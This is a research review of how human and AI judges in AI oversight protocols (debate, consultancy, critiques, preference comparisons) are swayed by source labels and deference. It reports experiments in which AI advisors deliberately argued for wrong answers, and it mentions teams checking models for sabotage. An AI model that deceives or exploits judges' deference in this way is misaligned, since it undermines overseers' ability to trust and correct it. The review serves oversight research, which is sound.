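Bowman and colleagues showed participants the right answer after every question, so they could learn when to trust the assistant. Jones and colleagues tested how much this kind of feedback matters. They asked people questions on physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, such as whether the Earth would be smoother than a billiard ball if shrunk to the same size. Each person then discussed five of the questions with an advisor. In the first four discussions, the advisor built up a record of being right or wrong, and the fifth tested how far people would still follow it.

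Experiment 3 provides the clearest comparison because the researchers randomly assigned both the advisor's record and whether people received feedback. Each participant had already answered the fifth question correctly, with an average confidence of 95%, and the AI always argued for the wrong answer on it. The table shows how often the AI changed people's minds in conversation.

| | AI right in all four earlier conversations | AI wrong in all four |
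|---|---|---|
| With feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Without feedback | 38% | 48% |

With feedback, people learned to discount an AI that kept making mistakes. Without feedback, the AI with the worse record was slightly more persuasive than the one with the better record, but the difference was not significant. This suggests that people failed to tell the two AIs apart rather than preferring the worse one.

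People deferred much more when they were less sure of themselves. In Experiment 2, they had little confidence on the fifth question and received no feedback. The AI persuaded about 90% of them, whether it had been right in all, half or none of the four earlier conversations.

People noticed some of the errors. In the early conversations of Experiment 3, without feedback, the AI persuaded those who disagreed with it 81% of the time when it argued for the right answer and 48% when it argued for the wrong one. But people who resisted a false argument on one question did not become more suspicious on a later one. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may have been sure enough to keep their own answer, but not to conclude that the advisor was unreliable.

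Feedback only partly solved the problem. In Experiment 1, people learned after each conversation that the advisor had been wrong, and they later rated an advisor that had made four mistakes at only 2.5 out of 7 for reliability. Yet that advisor persuaded 61% of them on the fifth question, where they had little confidence in their own answer. A team that asked its judges whether they trusted the AI could therefore underestimate how much the judges relied on it. The participants also could not tell whether the advisor was making honest mistakes or following instructions to mislead them, which would matter to a team looking for sabotage.

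Judges in real oversight will often have no such feedback. Practice questions with known answers would help only if the AI's accuracy on them predicted its accuracy on the real questions.

### Which kinds of help lead to over-reliance

Experiment 3 also included people who saw only a hint, such as "The correct answer is" followed by one of the options, under the words "The LLM Assistant says". These hints changed people's minds 17% of the time, compared with 42% for conversations. The instructions for the conversations mentioned only "an advisor". Naming an AI was not enough to produce as much deference as the conversations did. But the experiment had no hint attributed to a person, so it can't show whether naming an AI made any difference.

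Researchers at Google DeepMind have studied which parts of an AI's advice mislead people. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that raters who are "spoon-fed" an answer with a persuasive explanation might always defer to the AI. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested this with people who checked the accuracy of sentences written by Google's Gemini models. An AI fact-checker judged 88% of the sentences correctly, compared with 75% for people working alone. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, it judged only 60.5% correctly, and people did better.

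Human checks are most useful, and deference most dangerous, on those 280 sentences. In the simple model, an accuracy of 88% justifies a lean towards the AI of about 2.0, while 60.5% justifies only 0.4. Someone who had learned to trust the AI on ordinary sentences would trust it far too much on these.

Jain and colleagues gave different groups of people different parts of the fact-checker's output and compared these groups with one that got no help. Every group that got help knew it came from an AI and read warnings that it could be misleading.

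| What people saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Search results only | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and quotations | More accurate | No clear change |
| The AI's verdict alone | More accurate | No clear change |
| Verdict and confidence score | More accurate | Less accurate |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdict | More accurate | Less accurate |
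| Opposing cases from the AI | No clear change | No clear change |

Showing people the AI's verdict reliably did harm only when its reasoning or confidence score came with it. People who saw the verdict and the reasoning were right on 86% of the sentences that the AI had judged correctly, compared with 71% without help, but they lost so much accuracy on the sentences it had misjudged that there was no clear overall gain. Search results and quotations worked best, raising accuracy from 71% to 79% when the AI was right. When it was wrong, people with this help scored 64%, compared with 61.5% for those without help.

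People who saw the verdict alone did somewhat worse when it was wrong, and the result only just missed statistical significance, so "no clear change" does not mean that the effect was zero. The quotations the AI gave as evidence may also have been sound in some cases where its verdict was wrong. If so, quotations chosen to deceive would be less safe than these results suggest.

The opposing cases were a simple form of debate, in which one argued that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was not. They prevented over-reliance but did not make people more accurate. Jain and colleagues suggest that people may have ignored them, since they were twice as long as any other kind of help and the model had no training in arguing both sides. Recchia and colleagues' participants, who also read arguments for both answers, became better at spotting the AI's errors. The results of both studies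 suggest that hearing the other side reduces deference, but they differ on whether it improves judgment.

The best form of help also changed as people gained experience. By a later round, their unaided accuracy on the full set of sentences had risen from 75% to 83%. Quotations no longer made a clear difference on the sentences where the AI was unsure, and seeing its full reasoning, verdict and confidence made people less accurate than having no help.

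### Whether the AI label causes the deference

Everyone who received help in Jain and colleagues' study knew it came from an AI, so differences between the helped groups come from what they saw, not from a source label. For similar reasons, the other studies don't measure the label's effect either.

| Study | What the researchers varied | What people heard about the source |
|---|---|---|
| Recchia and colleagues, Study 1 | Arguments for both answers; news of a possible bonus | An AI that is usually right |
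| Recchia and colleagues, Study 2 | AI-written research suggestions | An AI that is usually right |
| Bowman and colleagues | Access to the assistant | An AI assistant |
| Jones and colleagues, Experiments 1 and 2 | The advisor's record; feedback differed between experiments | "An advisor" |
| Jones and colleagues, Experiment 3 | Record, feedback, and conversation or hint | "An advisor", or an AI for hints |
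| Jones and colleagues, Experiment 4 | A human or AI advisor; the advisor's record | "An advisor" |
| Jain and colleagues | The form of help | An AI fact-checker |

Experiment 4 comes closest to testing whether the source of advice affects how often people follow it, because some people talked to GPT-5 and others to another participant. People followed the AI 83% of the time and human advisors 65%. The researchers described both only as "an advisor", but 94% of the people who talked to GPT-5 realised it was an AI, so their beliefs may have contributed to the gap.

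GPT-5's messages were also about four times as long as the human advisors', and it used mathematics in 59% of its conversations, compared with 13% for people. When arguing for the right answer, GPT-5 made false statements in about 5% of conversations, while people did so in 35%, including made-up claims such as "Mount Everest isn't even a mile tall".

Among people who talked to a human advisor, 53% thought the advisor was an AI. On the final question, 51% of those who thought it was an AI were persuaded, similar to the 47% of those who thought it was a person. If believing that an advisor is an AI made people much more deferential, the gap should have been larger. This suggests that GPT-5's advantage came mainly from its text.

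That evidence is weak on its own. With only 123 people, the 95% confidence interval extends about 18 points either side of the observed difference, so it is hard to rule out a belief effect as large as the gap between GPT-5 and the human advisors. The researchers also did not assign these beliefs. But the quiz by Liu, Salvi and colleagues gave the same result for people with human partners, with a more precise estimate.

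In Experiment 4, a good record made a bigger difference to how many people GPT-5 persuaded than to how many human advisors did, which could still reflect a belief about machines. By the final question, GPT-5 persuaded 90% of people if it had always been right before and 55% if it had been right half the time. For human advisors, the figures were 51% and 45%, and the difference was not significant. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may expect a machine to behave consistently and so take its record more seriously. Alternatively, human advisors with good records may have failed to persuade people because they explained right answers badly.

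The gap between 83% and 65%, about 1.0 in log-odds, does not even set an upper limit on the label's effect. If people were averse to advice they recognised as coming from an AI, GPT-5's arguments would have persuaded even more people under a human name.

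## Where a label can distort debate, consultancy and preference comparisons

If a judge favours or penalises AI-labelled arguments by a constant amount, the bias cancels out when both sides of a choice carry the label but remains when only one does. The table shows how this applies to the main ways of using a human judge.

| What the judge assesses | What carries the AI label | Effect of a constant lean |
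|---|---|---|
| A debate between two AIs | Both sides | Cancels |
| Two AI answers | Both answers | Cancels |
| An AI's critique of an AI answer | The critique and the answer | Cancels if judges treat AI authors and AI critics alike |
| Consultancy | The only advisor | Survives, and harms accuracy in either direction |
| Open consultancy | The only advisor | Survives, and may help if the model is usually right |
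| A debate between a human and an AI | One side | Survives |
| An AI's critique of human work | The critique | Survives |
| A human answer and an AI answer | One answer | Survives |

Real judges may not apply the same bias to every AI argument, and a label may also change how well they tell correct answers from incorrect ones. Several experiments have tested debate and consultancy with human judges and known answers, but the four main ones did not randomise the source label. Nobody seems to have published a debate experiment that used known answers and randomised the label, so the evidence on labels is indirect.

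### What the judges knew about the debaters

Michael and colleagues used questions about science fiction stories that the judges could not read. Debaters and consultants could read the stories and show the judge short quotations, which the software confirmed were genuine. Judges could not see who else was taking part until they had given a verdict and filled in a feedback form.

Judges could probably still recognise an AI. The form included a question about whether they knew or could guess who else was in the session. In regular meetings, participants also shared tips for handling AI debaters, such as to "prompt the models as you would prompt ChatGPT" and to ask for a summary of the whole story, because an AI defending the wrong answer might give away the right one. Judges could follow this advice only if they could tell when they were dealing with a model.

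Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used similar questions in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, but all their debaters and consultants were AIs. They describe how they recruited and trained 21 judges, but not what they told the judges about the source of the arguments. The judges very likely knew the arguments came from AIs, because the next round usually appeared within 30 to 60 seconds after they asked a question, and a survey included questions about their views on the models.

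In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited Americans with either mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19 as judges. The judges assessed claims such as "Pregnant women with coronavirus are at an increased risk of severe illness" after questioning one or two GPT-4o advisors. Before they saw a claim, they rated their experience with AI tools such as ChatGPT, which would have led most of them to expect the advisors to be AI.

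In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used questions about little-known scientific and technological developments, such as whether US policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic flight or only funded early research. Both debaters were copies of Claude Opus 4.5, so judges had little reason to believe that only one was human.

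| Study | Who argued | Accuracy with debate | Accuracy with consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | 84% | 74% |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | 78% | 80% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | 88% | 78% |
| Rahman and colleagues | GPT-4o | 70%, up from 63% | 60%, down from 61% |
| Carro and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5 | 58%, up from 41% | 49%, down from 51% |

### Debates between two AIs

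Khan and colleagues' result is the best evidence that judges can do well while knowing that both debaters are machines. People answered 60% of the questions correctly without any arguments and 88% with a debate. People who could read the stories for as long as they liked scored 89% on a broader set of hard questions. The debate judges got only 12% wrong, and in two thirds of those cases the debater with the right answer had chosen its quotations badly, so if the AI label made these judges less accurate, it can't have done so by much.

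Verified quotations probably helped, since a judge can believe a genuine quotation without trusting whoever chose it. In the survey, 81% of judges said they relied mostly on quotations. Rahman and colleagues' judges had no verified quotations and could not open the sources their advisors cited, which could be unreliable. A label may matter more in that setting, although the study's lower accuracy could also be due to its harder subject.

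In Michael and colleagues' study, judges did 6 points worse with AI debaters than with human ones, but the difference was not significant. GPT-4 also debated badly. Judges gave it 1.6 out of 5 for engaging with its opponent's arguments, compared with 2.5 for people. This weaker debating is enough to explain the gap, even if believing that the debaters were AIs had no effect on the judges.

#### Trust in the opponent

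Judges depend less on trusting the speaker in debate than in consultancy. Michael and colleagues noticed that human consultants quoted more of the story per round than human debaters did. They suggest this is because a judge can't take a lone consultant's word for anything, while a debater's claim becomes more credible if a well-informed opponent fails to refute it.

However, an opponent's silence supports a claim only if the judge thinks the opponent would have noticed that the claim was false. A judge who believes that AIs miss obvious rebuttals will learn little from that silence. This belief would make unanswered claims on both sides less credible, but the two effects would not cancel out, because true claims are more likely to go unanswered than false ones. In the simple model of a verdict, the belief would reduce the merits term. It would have been a fair view of GPT-4 in 2023, but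 a judge who still held it when assessing a much better debater would be ignoring evidence.

#### When one AI sounds more human than the other

A constant penalty for AI-generated arguments cancels out only if judges see both debaters as equally machine-like. Two copies of a model can still sound different when they defend different answers. Khan and colleagues sometimes had another model criticise a debater's draft before the debater revised it, and found that debaters with the wrong answer were more likely to mention the critique in their final argument. The researchers filtered out these mentions. Otherwise, judges who disliked obviously artificial text might have voted against the wrong answer because of how it was written, which would have made debate look better than it was.

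Training could create a similar problem if judges prefer arguments that sound human, because a model rewarded for winning will learn to sound human. When both debaters are copies of that model, neither gains an advantage, but some of the training will have gone into making their arguments sound human instead of improving the content.

#### Confidence

A label could also change how sure judges are without changing which side they choose, which matters to a team that discards uncertain verdicts. When Khan and colleagues kept only verdicts with at least 75% confidence, accuracy in debates without judge interaction rose to 94%, but they lost 35% of the questions. If distrust of AI made judges less confident, more questions would fall below the threshold.

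Judges in Khan and colleagues' study were less confident than their accuracy justified. Distrust of AI need not be the reason, because Michael and colleagues found the same underconfidence in debates between people, except when judges were more than 90% sure.

#### How far debate beats consultancy

If judges lean towards whatever an AI tells them, debate should have an advantage over consultancy, because in a debate the lean applies to both sides and cancels out. All three experiments with models newer than the original GPT-4 found this advantage, but two of them are weaker evidence than the table suggests.

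In Carro and colleagues' study, the debate group started at 41% accuracy, below the 50% expected from guessing. The researchers had deliberately recruited many judges with false beliefs about the general topic. A judge who drops a false belief and then guesses will improve on average without having learned which answer is right. The group finished at 58%, or 53 correct verdicts out of 92, and guessing would produce a score at least that high about 9% of the time. The consultancy group started at 51%, so it had no deficit to make up.

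Rahman and colleagues ran the consultancy sessions first, then invited back 51 of the 68 judges for the debates, choosing those who had engaged most thoughtfully. The debate group therefore also had more practice. Before the debates, it was only about 2 points more accurate than the consultancy group, so selection probably doesn't explain the whole 10-point difference afterwards. But the selected judges may have been better at using the arguments.

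### A single AI consultant

Rahman and colleagues report their consultancy results separately for right and wrong consultants, and for consultants who agreed or disagreed with the judge at the start. Combining these figures shows how often judges held the position the consultant defended, before and after the session.

| | Consultant was right | Consultant was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Judges who agreed with it before | 62% | 39% |
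| Judges who agreed with it after | 84% | 63% |

Agreement rose by about the same amount whether the consultant was right or wrong. In log-odds, the merits term went from 0.46 to 0.57, while the lean towards the consultant's position went from almost zero to 1.1. Judges learned very little from the sessions about which claims were true and mostly moved towards whatever the AI was arguing. Recchia and colleagues' judges leaned about as far towards their model's position, but that model was usually right. The consultants here were right only about half the time, so no lean towards them was justified.

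Judges with mainstream views on COVID-19 were easier to mislead. They agreed with 71% of wrong consultants, compared with 53% for sceptical judges. The lean was about 1.4 among mainstream judges and 0.8 among sceptical judges. After debates, the two groups were almost equally accurate, at 71% and 69%. This would be expected if debate removed a lean that had been stronger among mainstream judges.

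Most of the improvement in debate, though, must have come from hearing the other side or from the selection of better judges, rather than from removing the lean. With merits of 0.57 and no lean, judges would have been right about 64% of the time, 3 points more than with the lean. In debate, they were right 70% of the time.

It is also unclear how much of the lean came from knowing that the consultant was an AI, because anyone who hears only one side of a case may move towards it. Michael and colleagues' human consultants persuaded judges of the wrong answer 40% of the time. If half the sessions had an honest consultant, judges must have accepted the right answer in about 88% of those, which gives a lean of 0.8. A lone human consultant can evidently produce a large lean.

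Khan and colleagues' analysis of judges' mistakes also suggests that blind trust plays a limited part. In 74% of the consultancies that judges got wrong, they failed to extract the key evidence from a consultant who was hiding it. In 14%, they went along with a wrong consultant who offered no plausible evidence. Only the second kind of mistake looks much like deference to a source.

The danger may grow as models become more persuasive. In tests with AI judges, Khan and colleagues generated several arguments and kept the one that another model rated most persuasive. This selection made judges more accurate in debate but less accurate in consultancy, where it helped consultants arguing for wrong answers more than those arguing for right ones. Carro and colleagues found that consultancy made people more confident without making them more accurate.

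### Whether judges doubted honest AIs

Michael and colleagues found that judges leaned the opposite way, toward rejecting the consultant's answer. When GPT-4 was the consultant, judges rejected its answer 87% of the time when it was wrong, but accepted it only 74% of the time when it was right. These rates give a merits term of 1.5 and a lean of −0.4, the same size as the aversion in the earlier examples.

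The researchers suggest that judges could often decide with confidence once they caught the AI in a clumsy lie, whereas no single moment with an honest AI removed their doubts. This is the closest the debate literature comes to evidence of aversion, so it is worth testing against other explanations.

Chance is one possible explanation for the difference in judges' accuracy. If the 76 sessions split evenly, judges were right in 33 of 38 sessions with a dishonest AI and 28 of 38 with an honest one. The 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about −5 to 31 percentage points.

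If the difference is real, the weakness of GPT-4's lies explains why judges did so well against dishonest consultants, but not why they did badly with honest ones. Clumsy lies should make it easier to trust an AI that hasn't been caught lying. Suppose judges faced 100 honest and 100 dishonest consultants, caught 80 of the dishonest ones and never wrongly accused an honest one. Of the 120 consultants they didn't catch, 100 would be honest. A sensible judge would believe all 120, and so would be right about every honest consultant and 80% of the dishonest ones.

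Something must therefore have made honest AIs look suspicious, perhaps general doubt about AI or the model's poor use of evidence. GPT-4 consultants provided only 169 characters of new quotation per round, compared with 402 for human consultants, and 26% of what they quoted was repetition. One tip participants shared was that an AI with very few quotations was probably lying. An honest AI that quoted too little would have fit this description.

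Even this explanation may depend on whom the judges believed they were reading. The tip was about AIs, which the participants considered bad at disguising a weak case, so judges might have forgiven the same thin argument from a person. An experimenter could test this by showing the honest AI's transcripts to new judges, labelled as an AI's in one condition and a human's in the other.

Judges also differed far more in how well they handled AI consultants than human ones. Some had probably learned how to question the model while others had not. A doubt shared by every judge would not by itself produce that much variation.

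#### Suspicion and the incentive to be honest

One advantage of suspicion over deference is that the protocol rewards a consultant more for telling the truth. The agent score difference, which measures this reward, was 1.7 for Michael and colleagues' AI consultants, whose judges leaned toward suspicion. It would have been 1.5 if the merits had been the same and the judges had not leaned either way. For Rahman and colleagues' consultants, whose judges leaned toward deference, it was 0.29, about half the 0.57 it would have been without the lean.

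By this measure, suspicious judges give a model a stronger incentive to be honest, even though they reject more of its honest advice. A team would still want to remove the suspicion if it needs correct answers now, but has less reason to if it uses verdicts only as a training signal.

### Debates between a human and an AI

Two contests between a human and an AI show how different the results can look, although neither had a right answer.

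In 2019, IBM's Project Debater argued for subsidising preschools against Harish Natarajan, a champion human debater. The audience knew which side was the machine. Support for the machine's position fell from 79% to 62%, and Natarajan won. In anonymised debates run by Belluzzo and colleagues (2026), by contrast, the AI won 51.2% of the time.

Aversion to AI would produce this pattern, but there are simpler explanations. AI debaters improved greatly between 2019 and 2026. The machine's side in the IBM event also began with so much support that it had more room to lose support than to gain it. And judges may still guess which debater is the AI when the debaters are anonymous.

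Still, a modest label effect would change the apparent winner. If an AI label moved verdicts against the AI by 8.6 percentage points, as much as manipulative rhetoric moved verdicts in Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues' debates, an AI that won 51.2% of anonymous debates would win about 43% of labelled ones. Anyone who ran only the labelled debates would conclude that people were clearly better debaters.

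Oversight may come to include debates between humans and AIs. Michael and colleagues propose that human judges assess debates between AIs, domain experts, or a mix of the two, and that developers use the verdicts to train an AI judge. They also suggest that people sometimes step in as debaters to expose weaknesses. If the human judges are averse to AI, the AI judge could learn to favour whichever side sounds more human, and might then apply that preference to debates between two AIs.

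### AI critiques of human work

When a judge reads a critique, they have to decide whether to believe the critic or the author. The table shows how often judges would accept a valid critique and an invalid one, given the penalty of 0.4 and merits of 1.0 from the earlier examples.

| Critic and author | Valid critique accepted | Invalid critique accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Human critic, human author | 73% | 27% |
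| AI critic, AI author | 73% | 27% |
| AI critic, human author | 65% | 20% |
| Human critic, AI author | 80% | 35% |

If an AI checks a person's work, aversion causes judges to miss 8 more of every 100 real flaws it points out, though they also dismiss more false alarms. If a person checks an AI's work, the bias favours the critic, and the same valid criticism is then 15 percentage points more likely to succeed. A team that compared human and AI critics by how often judges accepted their criticisms could easily mistake this gap for a difference in skill.

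If judges defer to AI, all these effects reverse. Judges would then be more likely to accept an AI's mistaken criticism of a person's correct work. This could matter in code review, where a confident but wrong AI comment might lead an engineer to break a working program.

The second row of the table depends on judges treating AI authors and AI critics alike, which they might not do. A judge could distrust an AI's essay because it seems inauthentic, yet trust an AI to find errors in it. That judge would accept too many critiques of AI work, even though both texts carry the same label. None of the experiments described so far randomised the labels on an answer and its critique separately, so we don't know whether people do this.

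A team can avoid part of the problem by asking judges to choose the more useful of two AI critiques of the same human answer. If the AI label lowers judges' opinion of both critiques equally, it doesn't affect which one they choose. The label still affects their judgment when they have to decide whether the answer is wrong.

### Comparisons between human and AI answers

Developers sometimes ask people to choose between a human answer and an AI answer, either to measure a model's progress or to train it. In the experiments on written texts, correct labels usually lowered the log-odds of choosing the AI's version by 0.17 to 0.66. If a label lowered them by 0.3, an AI answer exactly as good as the human one would win 43% of the time, and if it lowered them by 0.6, the AI answer would win 35% of the time. A developer who used a 50% win rate to decide when a model had matched people would therefore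 recognise this too late.

When training a reward model, the developer could avoid a constant penalty by using only comparisons between two AI answers. But the data would then contain no direct evidence about whether human or AI answers are better. Although the reward model could still rank AI answers, its scores would not reliably show whether a person's answer was better than the best of them.

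Pairs with one human-written and one AI-written answer are most valuable for the comparison that a label is most likely to distort. Even without a label, judges can penalise whichever answer sounds more artificial, including when an AI wrote both.

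## Deciding what to tell the judges

A team that runs an oversight protocol can tell judges nothing about who wrote the arguments, give every argument the same label, disclose each argument's true source, or disclose the source and its record of accuracy. Nobody appears to have compared all four options on questions with known answers, so the team has to rely on studies that tested one or two of them.

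### Telling judges nothing

Some evidence supports blind judging. In the fallacy experiment by Nahar and colleagues, readers who saw no label separated sound comments from fallacious ones better than any group that saw one. But hiding the label doesn't stop judges from guessing whether an AI wrote the argument.

Jones and colleagues told people only that they were talking to "an advisor", and Salvi and colleagues did not tell debaters whether they faced a person or an AI. Both teams asked people afterwards which they thought it was. The first two rows of the table show the answers. The last two rows are estimates of what would happen if a judge knew that one of the two debaters was an AI, compared them, and took 0.4 off the log-odds of whichever side seemed to be the AI.

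| | Jones and colleagues | Salvi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| AI partners taken for an AI | 94% | About 75% |
| Human partners taken for an AI | 53% | 48% |
| Estimated chance of picking out the AI in a comparison | 85% | 70% |
| Average penalty left on the AI, out of 0.4 | 0.28 | 0.16 |

Rough estimates from standard signal detection theory suggest that blind judging would remove between a third and three fifths of an unfair penalty in a debate between a human and an AI. That reduction is worthwhile, but a team should not call such a debate unbiased just because it had no labels.

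Blind judging would achieve much less with a single AI consultant. If 94% of judges recognise the AI without a label, withholding the label keeps very few of them from knowing that the argument is AI-generated.

#### How judges recognise an AI

In Jones and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5's messages were much longer than the human advisors' but arrived just as often, about every 30 seconds. GPT-5 produced text almost five times as fast as they did, even though the researchers had added a delay for every character. Only nine people mistook it for a person, too few to show whether this affected how much they followed its advice.

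Matching message length would not be enough to hide which arguments came from an AI. Salvi and colleagues told GPT-4 to write only a sentence or two at each stage, which made its texts shorter than people's, but most participants still recognised it. Its writing was more analytical and harder to read, while people used "I" and "you" more often. Participants tended to think easily readable text came from a human.

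In both studies, people were no better than chance at recognising other humans. If judges are averse to AI, they would therefore mark down some human debaters too in a blind protocol. This makes the contest fairer on average, but a debater's result then depends partly on whether a particular judge guesses that they are an AI.

### Rewriting the arguments in a common style

A team can easily remove some of these cues by setting a word limit and releasing both sides' arguments at the same time. It could also have a language model rewrite all the arguments in one style.

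*A Ship of Theseus* (2023) found that when a language model paraphrases a text, it changes the style much more than the content and pulls the style towards its own. A human argument rewritten by a model would therefore probably sound like an AI's. This would be acceptable in a debate between a human and an AI, since judges would then be equally suspicious of both sides.

Rewriting an argument may still leave some traces of its source. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025), researchers trained software to tell which language model had written a text. The software was about as accurate when another model had paraphrased the texts or translated them into Chinese. It was much less accurate when the texts had been summarised, but still better than chance. Software may notice patterns that people miss, and telling models apart is a different task from telling an AI from a person.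 But the software learned from rewritten examples, and a judge who reads hundreds of rewritten debates could too.

Summaries hide the source best in that study, but they also discard the most detail, and a judge may need that detail to find a mistake. Paraphrasing can also remove useful evidence. In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025), classifiers were more likely to describe a text's author as agreeable, and less likely to describe them as extraverted, after a language model had rewritten the text. An argument's tone can distract a judge, but it can also show that the author is unsure or hiding something.

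In Jones and colleagues' study, human advisors who had to argue for a wrong answer after choosing the right one themselves persuaded 26% of people on the final question, while those who argued for a wrong answer they had chosen themselves persuaded 43%. The evidence that sincerity mattered on this question is borderline (*p* = 0.051), but if it did, something in the insincere arguments was putting people off, and a fluent rewrite might deprive a judge of that cue.

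The rewriting model could also repair a bad argument or introduce a mistake into a good one. A team that uses one should keep quotations word for word and let each debater check the new version before the judge sees it. For most protocols, equalizing length and timing seems a better first step, because it doesn't change the reasoning.

### Giving every argument the same label

Nahar and colleagues' experiment in effect tested this option, because each participant saw the same label on all 32 comments. Readers were much worse at telling sound comments from fallacious ones when the label named a human than when it named an AI. So even a uniform label can affect judges' accuracy, and a reassuring one can make them less careful with every argument.

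When AIs have written all the arguments, the team can say so. When people have written some of them, the team can use a label such as "A person or an AI may have written this", which doesn't mislead judges but leaves them guessing, as they would without a label.

Calling a person's argument AI-generated, or an AI's argument human, would mislead the judges. Experimenters sometimes need false labels to separate the effect of the label from the effect of the text, and they can explain the deception afterwards. Nahar and colleagues told their participants at the end who had really written the comments. Jones and colleagues warned people in the consent form that the study involved some deception, and debriefed them later.

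False labels are harder to justify in a working protocol. Its judges come back day after day, so a debriefing would give them reason to doubt every later label, including a true warning that a model may be trying to deceive them. If the team never debriefs them, it is deceiving the people whose judgment it relies on, and they may find out from the style of the arguments anyway.

### Disclosing the source and how it chose its side

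Telling judges that an argument is AI-generated need not make it much less persuasive. Boissin and colleagues had people discuss conspiracy theories with an AI, and those who knew it was an AI changed their minds about as much as those who thought it was an expert.

The stronger argument for disclosure is that judges may need to know how the protocol works. Suppose a model answers 75% of questions correctly and a judge leans towards its answer by 1.1 in log-odds, as that record justifies. If the merits of the arguments move the judge 1.0 towards the correct answer, the judge will be right 79% of the time in open consultancy, where the model chooses which answer to argue for, up from 73% with no lean. If the experimenters switch to ordinary consultancy, where they choose the model's answer at random, and don't tell the judge, the same lean lowers accuracy to 68%.

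The judge in this example needs to know that a coin toss decided which answer the advisor would defend, but not that the advisor is an AI. A team can disclose the coin toss without identifying the author. It can also say that debaters earn a reward for winning, whether the reward is money for a person or a training signal for a model. Judges then know to give less weight to claims that a debater hasn't supported.

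Such warnings can make judges too suspicious. DiGiuseppe and Robison's warning about political bias made a chatbot less persuasive even though it was defending the consensus among economists. In a debate, the warning can apply to both sides, so general suspicion should largely cancel out. It won't with a single advisor, so the team should tell judges how often the advisor is wrong, not just that it might be.

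#### Adding a record of accuracy

A record of the AI's accuracy is more useful to a judge than a label alone, because the judge can use it to decide how much to rely on the AI. Recchia and colleagues told judges that their model was right most of the time, and the judges deferred to it about as much as its accuracy justified. However, every judge in the study was told this, so the study can't show that the information was responsible. Jones and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people relied more on systems that researchers had described as more accurate, though the advice in this line of research is usually a number, a binary choice or a short fixed text.

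The record also has to apply to the question the judge is deciding. In Jones and colleagues' fourth experiment, some advisors were right four times in a row and then argued for a randomly chosen answer on the fifth question. When the advisor was GPT-5, most people still followed it. Their trust was reasonable after four correct answers, but the record was no longer evidence that the advisor's answer was right.

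Teams should therefore tell judges which questions a model's track record comes from and whether the model was free to choose its answers. A single average can also mislead. The fact-checker in the study by Jain and colleagues was much less accurate on the sentences where it was least confident than it was overall, so judges would need both figures. If the team is looking for sabotage, a good record on routine questions is weak evidence against it.

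Judges may also treat the same track record differently depending on whether it belongs to a human or an AI, as they did with the human advisors and GPT-5 in that experiment. A team that publishes track records for both sides of a human-AI debate should not assume that judges will treat them alike.

### Giving the verdict to an AI evaluator

An AI evaluator can be given the text alone, without a label, typing speed or any other information. But evaluators often receive author names too, and experiments have produced conflicting results on how much the names affect them.

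Nahar and colleagues gave their comments to GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5, with the same instructions and labels that people had seen. No two labels produced significantly different ratings after correction for multiple comparisons. The labels also did not significantly change how well the models separated sound comments from fallacious ones. The results held when the researchers asked the models to reason step by step or act as experts, and when they tested two smaller open-weight models.

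The models resisted the labels but were not better judges than people in general. Gemini rated sound comments 1.24 points above fallacious ones, GPT-5.2 0.70 points and Claude 0.66. All three gaps are larger than the 0.42 for people who saw the human label, but smaller than the 1.47 for people who saw no label. The gaps measure accuracy imperfectly, since an evaluator may use only a narrow part of the scale and still rank the comments well.

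Haverals and Martin found the opposite with literary texts. Thirteen models compared Queneau's stories with GPT-4's versions, and chose GPT-4's 49.4% of the time with no labels, 29.8% with correct labels and 64.1% with swapped labels. The gap between correct and swapped labels was 34.3 percentage points for the models and 13.7 for people. Every model favoured the text labelled as human more than people did on average.

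The models showed a similar bias when the labels read "AI-authored" and "Human-authored", and even when the labels described the AI as "award-winning", so Queneau's fame does not explain the bias. GPT-4's writing does not explain it either, because the gap was 25.8 points in a second study where 14 models judged texts written by all 14.

Switching the labels changed the models' choice in about a third of cases, and the models often used the same criterion to defend the other text. Models chose GPT-4's failed attempt at a story without the letter "e" 29% of the time when it had the AI label and 64% when it had the human label, and one model praised it for "effectively omitting the letter 'e'". An evaluator's stated reasons are therefore not a reliable check for this bias.

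Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, asked four models how much they agreed with 4,800 statements on social and political topics. Each model rated every statement once with no source and once with each of nine sources, giving 192,000 ratings in total. The table shows how average agreement changed, in points out of 100, when the researchers attributed the statements to an unnamed language model.

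| Model | Change from no source to "an LLM" |
|---|---|
| Mistral | −0.85 |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | −0.53 |
| Grok 2 | −0.34 |
| o3-mini | +0.60 |

These effects are tiny, and part of them comes from naming any source. The first three models also agreed slightly less with statements attributed to "a person", and o3-mini agreed slightly more (+0.67).

Nationality mattered much more. Attributing the statements to "a person from China" lowered DeepSeek's agreement by 6.2 points overall and by 24.4 points on international politics. DeepSeek gave one statement in favour of Taiwan's sovereignty 85 out of 100 when it was attributed to "a person" and zero when it was attributed to "a person from China". The explanation in its output was that a Chinese person would be expected to support the One-China principle. Germani and Spitale suggest that models sometimes assess whether a view fits its supposed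 author instead of whether the argument is sound.

#### Why the results differ

Newer models may be less biased, but that can't be the whole explanation for the different results. Haverals and Martin finished testing in mid-2025, and their most biased model was the old GPT-3.5 Turbo, while Nahar and colleagues used more recent models. But Germani and Spitale's models were also from that earlier period, and both studies used reasoning models from DeepSeek, which showed a large bias in one and a shift of half a point in the other.

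The task probably matters more. The models Haverals and Martin tested chose between two texts with opposite labels. Without labels they were almost evenly split, so a small bias could change many choices. The other two studies used ratings of one text at a time. The models Germani and Spitale tested also agreed strongly with most of the statements, with average ratings above 90, which left less doubt for a label to resolve.

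Labels may sway judgments of logic as much as judgments of taste. The story without an "e" had a clear rule, and the models still followed the label. Nobody has tested this by giving the same models both tasks in both formats.

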